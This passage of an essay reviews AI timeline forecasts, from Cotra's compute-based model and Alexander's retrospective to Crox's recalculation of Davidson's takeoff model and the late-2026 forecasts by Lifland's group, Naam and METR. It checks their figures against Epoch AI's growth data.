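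But this hasn't made building the best systems easy. Epoch AI (2026) reported that AI companies had yearly revenues of tens of billions of dollars and were building individual data centres that cost similar amounts. They also need engineers who can keep many thousands of chips working together and notice when training goes wrong. This is the tremendous effort that Yudkowsky expected in 2008. The people closest to building dangerous AI may understand little about what goes on inside it, but they have a lot of money and are very skilled in other ways.

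Others can later match an advanced system for much less money. If better algorithms make training three times cheaper every year, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the cost of reaching any fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would then cost about $1 million in five years. The joke about mad science is about a fixed ability, destroying the world, so this falling cost is a better test of it than the rising cost of the most advanced systems.

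Followers may not have to train anything. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with a large enough computer can run or modify the models. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Chinese models of this kind, such as DeepSeek R1, were closing the gap with leading American systems released only months before. Someone who downloads one needs neither a theory of intelligence nor a data centre. If a new ability turns out to be dangerous, a few months is little time to learn how to make it safe before it is widely available.

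In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed leaks of information and shared standards among the things that keep one competitor from getting far ahead. He thought that modern innovations leaked more than ancient ones and that this "seems to bode well for our future". More leaks would reassure someone who worries about one project dominating the others, but not someone who thinks that any of the projects could be catastrophic, who would prefer fewer.

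The lag may also have grown since Epoch AI wrote about it. In a December 2026 passage about AI and codebreaking, Zvi assumed that American companies' closed models had a large lead.

### Cotra's good premises and late date

Yudkowsky said that anyone whose model was good enough to produce a date like 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. Cotra had done so, predicting that developers would keep improving AI by using more compute and that companies would pay enormous sums for it. On her trend, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. One estimate for GPT-4.5 is $400 million, a small error given that the cost had risen from little more than $1 million.

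Alexander thinks that Cotra's assumptions were mostly better than her critics', but that her date was about twenty years too late because effective compute grew much faster than she expected. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which used Epoch AI's data on what developers had done since 2020.

| Growth per year | Cotra's expectation | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
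| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other figures, which Alexander gives. (The two appearances of 3.6 are a coincidence.) Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at Cotra's rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

In logarithmic terms, roughly three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms. Cotra had expected their efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. Most of her evidence came from the AlexNet test, which had become an easy standard. The rest came from physical compute, partly because her model didn't include the possibility of longer training runs.

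If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms added a factor of three, compute contributed about 54% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and algorithms 46%. The same figures therefore count against Alexander's conclusion that AI's improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", by which he means giant data centres.

He also says that Cotra's shortest horizon is now "ruled out", because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds. This confuses METR's horizon, the length of a task that a finished system can complete, with Cotra's, the wait for feedback during training. Her short-horizon anchor required 10^30 FLOP with 2020's algorithms. Training compute that grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP doesn't reach that level until about the end of 2026, so developers have only just had a chance to test the anchor. They passed her human lifetime anchor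 of 10^24 within about a year without producing AGI, so that anchor has failed. They should reach the medium-horizon anchor of 10^33 in late 2029 if growth continues at that rate.

### How the corrected date came out at 2030

Crox's report card was mainly about a later model by Tom Davidson, who in 2023 extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development. In his model, systems that can do some research tasks help people find better algorithms and chips, which lead to systems that can do more of the research. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's summary was that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

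Alexander says the model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but leaves out that the faster growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040, in the version Crox used, to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a much lower estimate of how much compute is needed.

Crox guessed that the best systems of 2024, with around 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them requires about a million times more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated that doing all the tasks would require about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in Davidson's model. With both changes, the forecast was late 2028, and the average across slower and faster scenarios was 2030.

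Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how much compute AGI required. When Crox's estimate of that number changed 5,000-fold, his date moved by six years. He based the new estimate on what existing systems could do rather than on the brain, and Yudkowsky considered that better evidence. The estimate is still partly a guess, since Crox thought the true share of tasks might be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

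Both sides can claim some support from the result. Correcting Cotra's inputs gives a date that seems reasonable in 2026, which suggests that her general method was sound. But her largest mistake was about how fast people would learn, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. He had also said that ignorance of one factor was enough to ruin a forecast, and Alexander ends up agreeing that getting one parameter wrong "can ruin the whole project".

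Yudkowsky also expected people in 2040 to claim that everything since 2020 had followed a trend they had picked in hindsight. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Cotra, because she named her trend in advance. METR's task lengths are a better example of what he meant, because they have become one of the best-known trends in AI but METR began publishing them only in 2025.

### Could Cotra have known?

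Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. He thought the crucial number was the rate of Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had used single figures for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of compute. If she had used ranges, she would have found early dates more likely. Her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

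A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suspected that Cotra would have forecast a late date even if she hadn't underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, because social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable. In 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, Cotra said she had changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking more, not because of events. By the commenter's count, she made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

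Alexander replied that he had looked into this suspicion and now believed it less. He thought only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was working on the report, so she couldn't easily have chosen a different rate. This isn't quite right, because Cotra also mentions a 2013 survey of six fields. But that survey suggested that algorithms improved at a similar rate or more slowly, so it would have made her forecast later, if anything.

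Cotra's move to 2040 brought her closer to the dates that people now find plausible, but if the reader's description is accurate, she got there without correcting the main mistake, by changing other parts of the model. Nobody can know what she would have done with a better number.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The most recent forecasts depend less on comparisons with the brain and more on how much AI is already helping to build AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

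Lifland and colleagues had changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very rapid progress. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

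A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily be an AGI, since it might still be unable to do the work of an office clerk. But it could presumably help people build an AGI.

Ten days later, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts like this one predicted far too rapid progress. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. New data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks at work than the charts implied. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters predicted.

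Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so Naam and Lifland's group may both be right about the companies they describe. The two measures also differ, since AI could greatly speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks even if people still had to manage the long ones.

Another reader of Alexander's retrospective thought that if investors lost patience, companies would stop building new chip factories and compute would stop growing exponentially. Alexander guessed that Google or another rich company would carry on and the delay would be only a year or two, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

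More testing may not settle the date soon. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.
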